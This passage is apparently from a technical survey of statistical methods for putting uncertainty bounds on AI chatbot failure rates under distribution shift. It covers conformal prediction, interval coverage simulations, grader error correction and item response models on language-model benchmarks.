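Most applications of conformal prediction concern single inputs, not whole environments. Inputs from one bank tend to resemble each other, so a pool of inputs from eight banks is not exchangeable with inputs from a ninth. Duchi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios*, extend the method to data grouped this way without assuming any particular distribution. They also use limited information from the new environment to shrink the prediction sets. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a similar case, where a few observations from the new environment have already arrived, as they would have for the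 company after its first week at the ninth bank.

### Coverage lost when exchangeability fails

*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives an upper bound on the coverage that conformal prediction can lose when the data are not exchangeable. The bound uses the total variation distance between the probability distribution of the list of all n + 1 errors and the distribution of the same list after the new error is swapped with the i-th old one. The lost coverage is at most a weighted average of these distances over the old observations, so an observation adds little to the bound if its swap hardly changes the distribution.

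For independent observations the bound has a simpler form. Let dᵢ be the total variation distance between the distributions of the i-th observation and the new one. With equal weights,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (2/(n + 1)) Σ dᵢ.

If each of the 19 earlier banks is at a distance of 0.05 from the new one, the guaranteed coverage falls from 95% to 85.5%. At a distance of 0.5, it falls to zero. Actual coverage may be much higher, and can even rise if the new bank is easier to predict than the old ones.

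The theorem holds for any data, but the evaluator does not know the distances. The evaluator can partly remedy this by giving less weight to observations that are less likely to resemble the new one. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests favouring recent data. Suppose each observation gets 99% of the weight of the one after it, and the distribution changed abruptly k observations ago. The loss in coverage is then at most 0.99ᵏ, which is 37 percentage points after 100 observations and 5 points after 300.

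If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights do not reduce coverage, although they usually widen the interval. When the new observation has weight 1, the old weights must add up to at least 19 for a 95% interval to be finite, so a company with 19 past environments cannot discount any of them.

Even moderate differences between old and new cases can reduce coverage. When Barber and colleagues tested conformal prediction on the 2020 US presidential election, standard 90% intervals built from counties in the Eastern time zone covered 74% of the other counties.

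### One unknown shift strength

An evaluator with data from only one environment cannot measure the spread between environments. In *Calibrated inference*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022) work around this by assuming that the shift is the sum of many small random changes with no preferred direction. Their model divides all possible observations into m equally probable cells, multiplies each cell's probability by an independent random weight W, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The evaluator then draws n observations from the altered distribution.

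In large samples, the average of any measured quantity is then approximately normal around its value in the original distribution, with variance

δ²σ²/n, where δ² = 1 + (n/m) × Var(W)/E(W)².

Here σ² is the quantity's ordinary variance. The factor δ² is the same for the failure rate, the share of prompts in Spanish and the average length of a prompt. In one of the paper's simulations, with 1,000 observations and 200 cells, δ² is about 11. The usual interval is then too narrow by a factor of 3.3 and would cover the original value only about 45% of the time.

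The sample's own variance does not reveal δ, since every observation comes from the same altered distribution. Jeong and Rothenhäusler instead use several estimates of one quantity that would agree if there were no shift and no sampling error. In the simplest case, the K estimates are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Let S be their standard deviation. Then

(average estimate − true value) / (S/√K)

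follows Student's t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. Both δ and σ cancel, so this is a pivot that accounts for the shift as well as the sampling error.

The method's interval is for the value in the original, unaltered distribution. If the deployment distribution is itself another random alteration of the original, the interval has to be wider. In simulations with eight estimates, the method had much better coverage than ordinary intervals, especially with large samples and strong shifts. When one of the eight estimated the wrong quantity, the method overestimated δ and the intervals were too wide.

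A company may struggle to find eight separate estimates of its chatbot's failure rate, but it can usually observe many features of its traffic. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, use shifts in such features to predict shifts in outcomes that nobody has measured yet. Suppose the company records 20 features of each prompt, uncorrelated with one another and with failure, and their averages shift by a root mean square of 0.05 standard deviations between the evaluation and a sample of live traffic. Under the random model, the change in the failure rate, divided by the standard deviation of a single outcome and by 0.05, follows a t-distribution with 20 degrees of freedom. That standard deviation is 0.14 at a failure rate of 2%, so the 95% interval for the rate in the live sample is 2% ± 2.086 × 0.05 × 0.14, or 0.5% to 3.5%.

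The bank's shift towards disputed payments would not fit this model. Their share doubled from one question in seven, a move of 0.41 standard deviations, which is about eight times the typical movement in the example. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (Jin and Rothenhäusler, 2026) treats features that move this far as systematic shifts, corrects for them by reweighting, and applies the random model to the remaining shift.

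### Evidence from repeated experiments

Psychologists have produced good test data for these methods by running the same experiment at many sites. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler analysed 680 studies at 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses. For each pair of sites, they tried to predict the second site's result using the full results from the first but only the participants' background characteristics from the second.

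Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the shift covered fewer than 95% of the results. Adjusting for age, gender, education and similar characteristics did not fix this, and sometimes lowered coverage, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Jin and colleagues then assumed that the unexplained shift, measured in standard deviations, was no larger than the shift in the observed characteristics. Intervals based on this assumption reached 95% coverage for most hypotheses. Intervals based on a KL ball also reached 95% coverage but were much wider.

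The limit of one is mainly an empirical finding about these sites. If the two shifts had equal variance, the unexplained one would be larger about a third of the time. In most of these experiments, the researchers also assigned treatments at random with fixed probabilities, which kept one source of variation constant across sites. A chatbot's failure rate has no such fixed component, so an evaluator would need to check the ratio on past deployments.

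Coverage was less reliable where the sites differed in more complicated ways. Jin and Rothenhäusler's intervals covered well in one of the same projects, whose organisers had invited laboratories where they expected the original finding to hold. They also reached at least 95% coverage in a study whose researchers had deliberately chosen different groups of participants. But when the method used one US state's data to predict the share of people in another state with incomes above $50,000, coverage was too low for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee, though still much better than with reweighting alone.

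Li and colleagues tested forecasts based on many past studies, which is closer to the case of the eight banks. A review of published experiments had found that about two thirds of infants prefer a character who helps over one who hinders. When 37 laboratories repeated the experiment with one protocol, 49% of infants chose the helper. The forecasts for individual laboratories, made from the published studies, fell short of 95% coverage under all four models Li and colleagues tried. They suspect that unmeasured differences between sites caused the shortfall. Selective publication is another problem. They cite a comparison of 15 psychology topics in which combined published estimates were nearly three times as large as those from the matching multi-site experiments. An AI company would face the same bias if banks with bad early results dropped out before it could measure them.

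There is less evidence about small numbers of environments. The smallest case in Li and colleagues' simulations had 20 studies. The true effects followed a skewed distribution, and intervals that estimated its shape from the data had slightly less than 95% coverage even without selective publication. Their coverage improved with more studies but was still too low with 100. For three of the four models, the t-based intervals were wider and had higher coverage with 20 studies than with 100.

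With eight environments, the t-interval is exact if the log-odds are normal and measured without noise, but eight values are too few to check normality. Suppose that a tenth of banks have a failure rate of 20% and the rest have a rate of 1%. The interval from eight banks then covers a new bank about 96% of the time, but it covers a new bad bank only 57% of the time. This is because 43% of samples contain no bad bank, and the intervals from those samples never include the 20% rate.

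### When deployment is unlike any past draw

All these intervals assume that the same process generates the new environment and the old ones. Li and colleagues state this condition explicitly and note that, if it fails, even an unlimited number of past studies does not guarantee the stated coverage. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings where experimenters try to keep conditions the same. Their example of differing conditions is one study that recruits students and another that recruits only middle-aged people.

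A new tool can break the assumption in the same way. Suppose the company adds the document search described earlier, which raises a 1% chance of failure to 5%, and suppose it multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor at every bank. If τ is 0.7, the interval from eight banks without the tool covers the failure rate at a new bank with the tool only about half the time. With a very large number of old banks, coverage falls to about 35%. It stays above zero, unlike the ordinary interval's coverage, because the prediction interval never shrinks to a point.

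Even a change in inference settings can reduce coverage. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, coverage on one benchmark averaged 64% instead of 90% when the numerical precision or sampling temperature differed from the one used for calibration. An evaluator who can list the possible configurations in advance can calibrate on each one and use the most cautious threshold, which protects against all the listed configurations but not against unlisted ones.

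New users are less of a problem if they resemble earlier ones. A company that has measured its AI's failure rate at 19 banks in different countries has some basis for predicting the rate at a twentieth bank, but little for predicting the rate at a hospital.

Attackers can try many environments and keep the worst, which breaks exchangeability even if they never leave the population that the evaluator sampled. Suppose an attacker tries M environments from the same population as the evaluator's 19. The highest failure rate among all M + 19 is equally likely to be in any one of them, so the attacker finds an environment worse than the evaluator's worst with probability M/(M + 19). This probability is the usual 5% for one random environment, 50% for 19, and 84% for 100.

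## Simulation studies of coverage without a shift

Every correction for a shift starts from the results of an evaluation. If an interval often misses the true failure rate under the evaluation's own conditions, adjusting it for deployment cannot make it reliable. Researchers can check this by simulation. They choose a true failure rate, generate many sets of test results from it and count how often the resulting intervals contain that rate.

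### Small benchmarks and rates near zero

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. For each size they drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 sets of results at each rate. With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and both Wald and bootstrap intervals did worse on smaller benchmarks. The exact binomial interval contained the true rate more often than its stated level. Wilson intervals came close to the stated coverage at every size, as did Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely before the test. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

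Bowyer and colleagues averaged their coverage figures over all true failure rates, and only about 1% of their simulated models had rates below 1%. The Bayesian interval also assumes the same uniform distribution that generated the rates, so its average coverage is 95% by construction. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did no worse than the Wald interval, but average coverage can be good even if coverage at very low rates is poor.

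The table shows results at two such rates with 100 independent tests. It includes the Agresti–Coull interval, which adds two failures and two successes to the data and then applies the Wald formula.

| 95% interval | Result after no failures in 100 tests | Coverage at a true rate of 0.1% | Coverage at a true rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
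| Wilson | 0% to 3.7% | 90.5% | 99.0% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.03% to 3.6% | 90.5% | 0% |
| Agresti–Coull | 0% to 4.6% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| Exact binomial | 0% to 3.6% | 99.5% | 99.0% |

The Bayesian interval has zero coverage at a true failure rate of 0.01% because it always leaves out the lowest 2.5% of the posterior probability. Its lower limit is 0.025% after a test with no failures and higher after any failure. Bowyer and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the most probable rates. After a test with no failures, that version runs from 0% to 2.9%, so it includes 0.01%.

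Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, tested similar intervals for text classifiers. The samples had 10 to 250 texts, and the true success rates ran from 50% to 95%. At the higher success rates with fewer than 50 texts, coverage of the Wald interval was often below 90% and sometimes 60% or less. Wilson, Agresti–Coull and exact intervals all did well. Anglin also corrected the bootstrap by adding one success and one failure to the data before resampling. After 100 tests without a failure, the corrected version gives a failure rate interval of about 0% to 2.9%, while the ordinary bootstrap gives a single point. The simulations stop at a success rate of 95%, so they do not test failure rates below 5%.

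*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides the widest comparison of methods and introduces a software package called evalstats. Arawjo simulated evaluations with 15 to 100 items, using both invented distributions and random subsets of real benchmark results, and recorded each method's average and worst coverage. Bootstrap intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere. For a single pass or failure rate, evalstats uses Wilson intervals, which are a sensible default for ordinary rates. For rare and serious failures, the exact interval is safer because its coverage is guaranteed.

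For two models that answer the same questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that allows for correlation between the models' results. Arawjo found that a much simpler method by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage. The Bonett-Price method adds one to each of the two counts of questions that only one model failed, then applies a normal approximation. In the earlier comparison of the bank's chatbots, A alone failed 40 of the 400 questions and B alone failed 20, so the method gives an interval of 1.2 to 8.8 percentage points for A's failure rate minus B's.

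### Related questions

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage, where a model's errors tend to occur together. Intervals based on a standard error corrected for this grouping still had too little coverage on small benchmarks. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every size. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for this problem.

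Anglin simulated a classifier on several texts from each person. It was right 90% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people, so the correlation between being right on two texts by the same person was about 0.1. With 20 people and 30 texts each, the survey correction that Kaur used reduces the 600 texts to an effective sample size of about 154. An interval that treated all 600 as independent would be half as wide as it should be and have coverage of roughly 68%.

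Using the effective sample size in the Agresti–Coull formula raised coverage to 93.0%. Coverage was still below 95% because 20 people give only a rough estimate of how much people differ. To correct for this, Anglin replaced the normal cut-off of 1.96 with 2.09, from Student's t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom, and coverage rose to 94.7%. Kaur warns that the effective sample size is a heuristic, but these results support it as a working method if the analyst also corrects for the number of groups.

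### One set of results, two intervals

An interval calculated with a sound formula can still be badly wrong if it is for the wrong target. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. Many analysts would pool the 495 results for a model and calculate one binomial interval. For the typical model, this interval was about half the correct width for the failure rate on new problems, and about twice the correct width for the failure rate on these 99.

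Both errors come from combining two sources of variance. Let pᵢ be the model's chance of failing problem i. The variance of pᵢ between problems, B, measures how much the problems differ in difficulty for this model. The average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), W, measures how much the result varies when the model attempts the same problem again. The variance of a single result, for a random problem and a random run, is B + W. With N problems and R runs of each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

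- B/N + W/(NR) for new problems
- W/(NR) for the fixed set.

The pooled formula uses (B + W)/(NR) for both new problems and the fixed set. For new problems, it divides B by 495 even though there are only 99 independent draws of difficulty. For the fixed set, the formula should omit B, because a repeat of the evaluation would use the same problems.

GPT-4.1 failed 40.4% of its runs, with B at 0.188 and W at 0.055. Its pooled interval was 8.6 percentage points wide, compared with 18.2 points for the new-problem interval and 4.1 points for the fixed-set interval.

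Zhou and colleagues then simulated 1,000 sets of results for each of three models, using the variances they had measured. The pooled interval contained the failure rate for new problems in only 60% to 72% of cases and the rate for the fixed set in nearly all of them. An interval designed for the fixed set contained that set's rate in 91% to 95% of cases, but the rate for new problems in only 12% to 48%. A bootstrap that resampled whole problems contained the rate for new problems in about 95% of cases. It does well here, despite Arawjo's warning, because there are 99 problems and the failure rates are far from zero.

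When Zhou and colleagues used intervals for new problems to rank the 16 models, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs were too close to separate. More runs would hardly help, since they reduce only W. On average, a model had the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. For the typical model, unlimited runs of each problem would make the interval only 14% narrower than a single run would. This reduction would probably be larger if the models' word choices were more random. The problems were the latest ones on a website, so treating them as a random sample of future problems is an idealisation.

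A narrow interval on the fixed set still requires repeated runs, because one run per problem is not enough to estimate W. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, prove a related result for a fixed list of planned runs. Suppose an evaluator plans five runs of every task but can complete only one. If 40% of the tasks fail in all five runs and the rest never fail, one run of each gives the exact failure rate. If every task fails in two of its five runs, one run of each gives about 40%, with random error. The evaluator cannot tell these cases apart, so an interval that is valid for both must be wide enough for the second.

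On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, Cheng and colleagues ran all 880 tasks once and a random 220 of them a second time. They used the number of disagreements between first and second runs to bound how much the missing runs could change the score. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the resulting intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 randomly chosen runs. The median reduction in width was 30.6%.

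### Treating difficulty as a random draw

Conditional likelihood removes item difficulties from a comparison, but a failure rate depends on them. The NIST publication by Keller and colleagues uses generalized linear mixed models, which treat the difficulties as random draws. In the simplest version, the item difficulties in the Rasch model come from a normal distribution with mean zero and an unknown standard deviation, so the software estimates one standard deviation instead of hundreds of separate difficulties. Averaging the chance of failure over this distribution gives the failure rate for the wider population of questions.

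This average can be far from the failure rate on a typical question. If a chatbot fails a question of average difficulty 1% of the time, its overall failure rate is about 1.6% when the standard deviation of difficulty is 1, and about 4.4% when it is 2. The hardest questions account for most of the increase.

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated results and on results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. NIST reports that a well-specified mixed model gives estimates similar to those from a simple average, but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the model makes extra assumptions about question difficulty, which the evaluator can partly check against the data.

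A mixed model also separates the variance between questions from the variance between attempts at the same question. The tested models averaged about 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables of data and one about logical arguments. Their results varied more between questions on the table problems, but more between attempts on the argument problems. An evaluator who wanted a more precise estimate for the wider population would therefore gain more from adding new questions to the table set, but more from repeating existing questions in the argument set.

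An evaluator who is interested only in the fixed set can avoid assuming a distribution of difficulties. Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, constructs intervals with guaranteed coverage for every possible set of item probabilities, provided that the runs are independent. The method inverts a test, as Clopper and Pearson did, but each candidate is a whole distribution of failure probabilities across the items instead of a single rate:

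1. Run every item n times, and for selected values of k record the share of items with at least k failures.
2. For each candidate distribution, calculate the expected shares and how much they would vary between repeats of the evaluation.
3. Reject the candidate if any observed share is too far from its expected value.
4. Report the range of failure rates, or of any other average over the items, among the remaining candidates.

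The calculation in step 2 leaves out the variance between items, so the interval can be narrow when the model fails each item either almost always or almost never. The guarantee covers all such averages at once, including ones the evaluator chooses after seeing the results.

Its drawback is extra width. In simulations with 100,000 draws per setting, the true distribution failed Ye's test at most 0.2% of the time, although the method allows 5%. Ye compared the intervals with those from AMARI, an approximate method that handles one quantity at a time and has no guarantee in small samples. Both methods estimated a measure close to the share of problems that a model can ever solve. In simulations, Ye's intervals were typically 31% wider than AMARI's with 32 runs per problem, about equal with 128 and 37% narrower with 512. On stored results from real models, they were 29% wider with 128 runs.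 A common bootstrap gave even narrower intervals than AMARI on those results, but in some cases they never contained the true value.

With 1,000 problems and 128 runs of each, the typical width of Ye's interval rose from 6 points for the fixed set to 15 when it also covered the wider population, compared with 6.5 for AMARI. For some quantities, such as the share of questions that a chatbot can ever fail, the data can give only a lower limit even for the fixed set, because a chatbot that answers a question correctly 128 times may still fail on the next attempt.

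### Errors by the grader

All these simulations assume that the grader labels every response correctly. If it does not, its error rates are further nuisance parameters, and more tests will not remove the bias they cause. A grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of true failures that it flags, and its specificity, c, is the share of acceptable responses that it passes. If the true failure rate is r, the grader flags a share

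g = s × r + (1 − c)(1 − r)

of the responses. Solving for r gives

r = (g − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1),

which requires s + c to be greater than 1.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, and it flags 94 of the bank chatbot's 2,500 responses, or 3.76%. The corrected failure rate is (0.0376 − 0.02)/0.88, or 2.0%. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 4.5%, and applying the same formula to its limits gives 1.2% to 2.8%. More than half of the flagged responses are acceptable, because when true failures are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

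The correction is therefore very sensitive to specificity. If the true specificity were 97% instead of 98%, the corrected failure rate would be 0.9%. If an evaluator estimated specificity from 200 acceptable responses and the grader wrongly flagged four of them, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate would be 0.5% to 5.0%. The upper end is higher than the share of all responses that the grader flagged, so the results would be compatible with no failures.

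Prediction-powered inference combines human and model labels without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. The evaluator asks people to label a random sample of the responses and calculates

human failure rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate for all responses − grader's rate in the sample).

The weight λ is close to 0 for a useless grader and close to 1 for an excellent one.

Suppose people label 300 of the 2,500 responses and find 6 failures. The grader flags 12 of the 300, including 5 of those 6. The human labels alone give a failure rate of 2.0%, plus or minus 1.6 points. The best weight is about 0.41, and the combined estimate is 1.9%, plus or minus 1.3 points. Both margins are rough because they rest on only six failures. As Arawjo notes, the correction inherits any weakness the underlying interval has in small samples.

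Arawjo applied this method to nine common significance tests and simulated 2,046 scenarios for each, with various biases in the grader and no true difference between the systems being compared. The corrected tests found a false difference about 5% of the time, as intended, but tests on the grader's raw labels often had a far higher error rate. Arawjo validated only two of the nine tests for pass-or-fail labels.

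Raw labels could still produce a false difference between systems when the grader agreed closely with human raters. For scores on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement on common measures was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". For pass or fail labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. This is probably because a consistent grader with a slight bias toward one system produces a small false difference with very little noise around it.

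The human labelers must label a random sample of responses. If they check only the responses the grader flagged, they will never find the failures it missed. Arawjo's simulations confirm that the tests can fail to keep their stated error rates when the choice of responses to label depends on what the labels would be.

For the same reason, a correction from the evaluation may not work in deployment. Suppose the chatbot's failure rate stays at 2%, but customers write longer messages and the grader's specificity falls from 98% to 95%. The grader then flags 6.7% of responses, and the old correction gives an estimated failure rate of 5.3%. Underestimating the failure rate is more dangerous. If the true rate doubles to 4% while sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% because the new failures are harder to recognise, the grader flags 4.3% of responses and the corrected estimate is only 2.6%.

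The grader's sensitivity can change even if the grader doesn't, because sensitivity is an average over the failures in a given set of responses. If the grader catches most wrong balances but few wrong answers about disputed payments, its sensitivity falls when disputes become more common. To keep the correction valid, the bank would need people to label a new random sample of responses from deployment.

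## Experiments on whether difficulty and error guarantees carry over

Simulated test results follow whatever statistical model the researcher chose, but results from real AI models may not. Under the Rasch model, each item has the same difficulty for every AI model, which is a strong assumption.

### One difficulty for every model

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. One task has 250 yes-or-no questions. One model, BgGPT, got all 122 questions with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong, as if it always answered "Yes". Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the exact opposite.

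BgGPT failed all 128 "No" questions and none of the 122 "Yes" questions, and Hebrew-Gemma did the opposite. Because exactly one of the two models failed each question, the earlier method estimates an odds ratio ψ of 128/122, or 1.05, with an interval from about 0.8 to 1.4. Under the Rasch model, that interval would apply to any selection of the questions, but it doesn't hold for the "No" questions alone or the "Yes" questions alone. The estimate is close to 1 only because the task has nearly equal numbers of each.

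Most differences are less extreme. A version of Phi-3-mini answered 3,253 of the 5,761 questions correctly and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered 3,239. Exactly one of the two models failed on 2,158 questions, DeepSeek on 1,086 of them and Phi on 1,072. The interval for ψ runs from 0.93 to 1.10, which suggests that the two models are almost equally likely to fail any given question.

The way failures divide between tasks is evidence against a single ψ. On questions about adjective order, Phi failed 8% and DeepSeek 44%. On questions about geometric shapes, Phi failed 78% and DeepSeek 44%. DeepSeek's odds of failure were therefore about 9 times Phi's on the adjective task and about 0.2 times Phi's on the shapes task, whereas under a single ψ the same model would have the higher odds of failure on both. The 2,158 disagreements alone are not evidence against a single ψ, because two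 models that each had a 56% chance of success on every question would disagree on about half of them by luck.

Luo and colleagues describe such patterns by adding one term to the Rasch model. They place every AI model and every item on a two-dimensional map and subtract the distance between them from the log-odds of success. This distance depends on both the model and the item, so it doesn't cancel when two models are compared on the same item. In a test on 100 of the models, the extra term improved predictions of hidden responses in all ten trials, even after allowing each model's performance to vary by task and by correct answer.

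Some of the pattern comes from the scoring procedure. In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions either by the probability of the option's label, such as "B", or by the probability of its full text. They used the same prompt for both, but success depended more on which option was correct when they scored labels than when they scored full text. An item's difficulty for a given model therefore depends partly on how the evaluator scores the answer.

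Estimating and removing this effect is not a reliable remedy. When Luo and colleagues excluded each model's estimated tendency to do well on particular answers, Phi dropped from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. In the 18-model experiment, a similar adjustment to the label-based scores reduced their rank correlation with the text-based scores from 0.98 to 0.90.

### Safety prompts on a Rasch scale

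The safety prompts of Wang and colleagues allow a more sensitive test, because each of their nine reference models answered each prompt 40 times. With only one answer per prompt, a poor fit can go undetected. Suppose the Rasch model predicts a 50% chance of passing an item and the true chance is 80%. The usual fit statistic divides the squared prediction error by its expected value under the Rasch model, so it averages 1 when the Rasch model is correct. With one answer, the statistic is exactly 1 in this example too, because a pass and a failure are equally far from 50%. With 40 answers, the corresponding statistic averages about 15.

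Wang and colleagues re-estimated the difficulties nine times, leaving out a different model each time. If the Rasch model were correct, only sampling error would change the estimates. The median change was between 0.08 and 0.12 logits (units of log-odds) in the four categories they tested, or 2.5 to 3.6 times what simulations from the fitted Rasch model produced. A change of 0.12 logits alters the odds by only 13%, but in every category at least one item's difficulty changed by more than 10 logits. The models' estimated abilities changed much less, by at most 0.08 logits when a model was left out, because errors on single items largely average out over hundreds of items.

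Predictions for individual items were poor. Wang and colleagues hid a tenth of the model–item pairs and predicted each pass rate from the rest. The typical error was 22 to 26 percentage points. The randomness of 40 answers can explain at most about 8 of those points, and some of the remainder arises because each item's difficulty was estimated from only nine models. If the Rasch model predicts a failure rate of 50% and the true rate is 75%, the true odds of failure are three times the predicted odds.

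Richer models with separate discriminations, guessing rates or several dimensions of ability fitted the visible data better, but in three of the four categories they all predicted the hidden pairs worse. In the fourth, refusal of harmful requests, a model with discrimination and guessing did best.

Wang and colleagues also placed five new models on the scale twice, once using a small set of items matched to each model's ability and once using all the items. Under the Rasch model, the two estimates should differ only by chance. For models within the range of the original nine, the average gap was 0.13 to 0.24 logits, part of which is random error from the smaller set. Phi-4-reasoning-plus was better than all nine at resisting pressure to accept a false claim, and its two estimates were 1.78 and 3.13, which is nearly a fourfold difference in the odds.

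### One difficulty in every language

The earlier comparison of models in English and 13 other languages assumed that translation leaves an item's difficulty unchanged. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this assumption on about 100 models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. They fitted the Rasch model separately in each language and aligned the scales using the items whose difficulty ranks varied least. Then they checked whether each remaining item was harder or easier than in English.

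On a set of 250 maths problems, an average of 48% of the tested items had changed significantly in difficulty, and the mean size of the change was 1.14 logits, which multiplies or divides the odds by about 3. On Global MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, 32% of items had changed and the mean size of the change was 1.50 logits. Swahili had the highest share of changed items on Global MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest share on the maths problems, at 63%.

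These changes are larger than the average English advantage of 0.79 logits in the earlier study. They don't refute that result, because changes in opposite directions cancel when averaged over many items. A general tendency for translation to make questions harder would not cancel, but Dhar and colleagues cannot measure it because their method assumes that the difficulty of the items used for alignment has not changed.

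Comparisons between two models in the same language are safer, provided that a clumsy translation makes a question harder by the same amount for both. Dhar and colleagues' results suggest that this is roughly true for the models they tested. They used the Rasch model to select half the items in one language, then ranked models by their accuracy on that half. For models left out of the fitting, the median rank correlation between this accuracy and accuracy on the full benchmark in another language was 0.95 for the maths problems and 0.88 for Global MMLU. Discrimination carried over much less well than difficulty. On a scale where 1 means that the items rank identically in every language, the maths problems scored 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination, using the statistical model that estimates both.

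### Certified error rates under an imposed shift

An evaluator can also guarantee an error rate directly by letting a system decline the questions on which it is least reliable. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that answer only when a confidence score is above a threshold. The paper certifies a threshold if the exact binomial upper limit for the error rate among answered questions is below a target, here 10%.

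A safe system can still fail to get a certificate. A system with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 answered test questions for an 80% chance of passing. Certifying 50 groups of users at once raises this to 450 questions per group, or 13,407 per group if the true error rate is 9%.

Priye and colleagues then deliberately changed the test conditions on CLINC, a dataset of requests to a virtual assistant, some of which are outside the assistant's scope. They raised the share of out-of-scope requests from 6.25% in the original pool to 30%. With the old thresholds, the error rate among answered requests was 24.7%, far above the certified 10%.

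Reweighting with the exact density ratios restored the guarantee and lowered the error rate to 6.5%, but the system answered only 45.5% of requests. With ratios estimated by a classifier, it answered 68.7% of requests, but the error rate was 13.3%, again above the limit.

The researchers simulated a conditional shift by turning some of the confident correct answers into errors without changing the requests. The density ratios were then all 1, so reweighting had no effect. Recalibrating on new labels from deployment did help at a severity of 5%, bringing the error rate to 8.7% with 51.7% of requests answered. At a severity of 10%, no run produced a certificate. This was reasonable, because when about a tenth of the most confident answers are wrong, no threshold can be expected to keep errors safely below 10%.

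New labels are useful only if someone notices that they are needed. Priye and colleagues tested a monitor that labelled 5% of traffic and checked for changes at 40 points, with a correction for repeated checks. Within 2,000 probes, it detected a conditional shift of 2.5% only 11.3% of the time. Much of the reason is that small changes take many labels to detect. Even a single test at the 5% level needs about 540 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5%. A developer who labels one request in twenty would answer nearly 11,000 requests before collecting that many labels.

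### Guarantees that fail when the settings change

Conformal prediction, which builds sets of answers from the ranks of past errors, can lose its guarantee even when the questions and the model's weights stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* tested eight small language models at every combination of three levels of numerical precision and four sampling temperatures. A lower temperature makes the model's probabilities more extreme. The table gives the eight models' average coverage at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a target of 90%.

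| Benchmark | Calibrated on the same settings | Calibrated on other settings, average | Calibrated on other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth benchmark, about choosing actions on a phone, the average losses were only a few points.

A guarantee that depends on a model's stated probabilities can be more fragile than the model's failure rate, because temperature changes the probabilities without changing the top choice. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the correct one a probability of 12% at a temperature of 1. This probability rises to 27% at a temperature of 2 and falls to 2% at 0.5. A rule calibrated at 2 might include every answer with a probability of at least 20%. At 0.5 the same rule leaves out the correct answer, although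 the model's top choice and the failure rate of that choice are the same as before.

The size of the coverage loss was hard to predict. With precision fixed at 4 bits and results averaged over the deployment temperatures, worst-case coverage on DBpedia-14 ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. Calibrating on a mixture of all twelve settings still gave only 68.6% coverage on MMLU-Pro in the conditions of the table, because a guarantee on average coverage across a mixture allows low coverage in one part of it. Using the most cautious of the twelve thresholds restored the target coverage in nearly every case but produced larger sets of answers.

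### Interval methods on engineering data

Engineers often apply a model outside the conditions in which they measured its errors, for example to concrete older than any specimen in the laboratory. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, compared 12 ways of constructing 95% prediction intervals on seven engineering datasets. They split each dataset in three ways: at random, with a moderate shift that left some overlap, and with a hard shift. In five datasets, the hard shift went beyond the range of the training data. In the other two, it was a new type of engine fault and a change from autumn to winter for an air-quality sensor.

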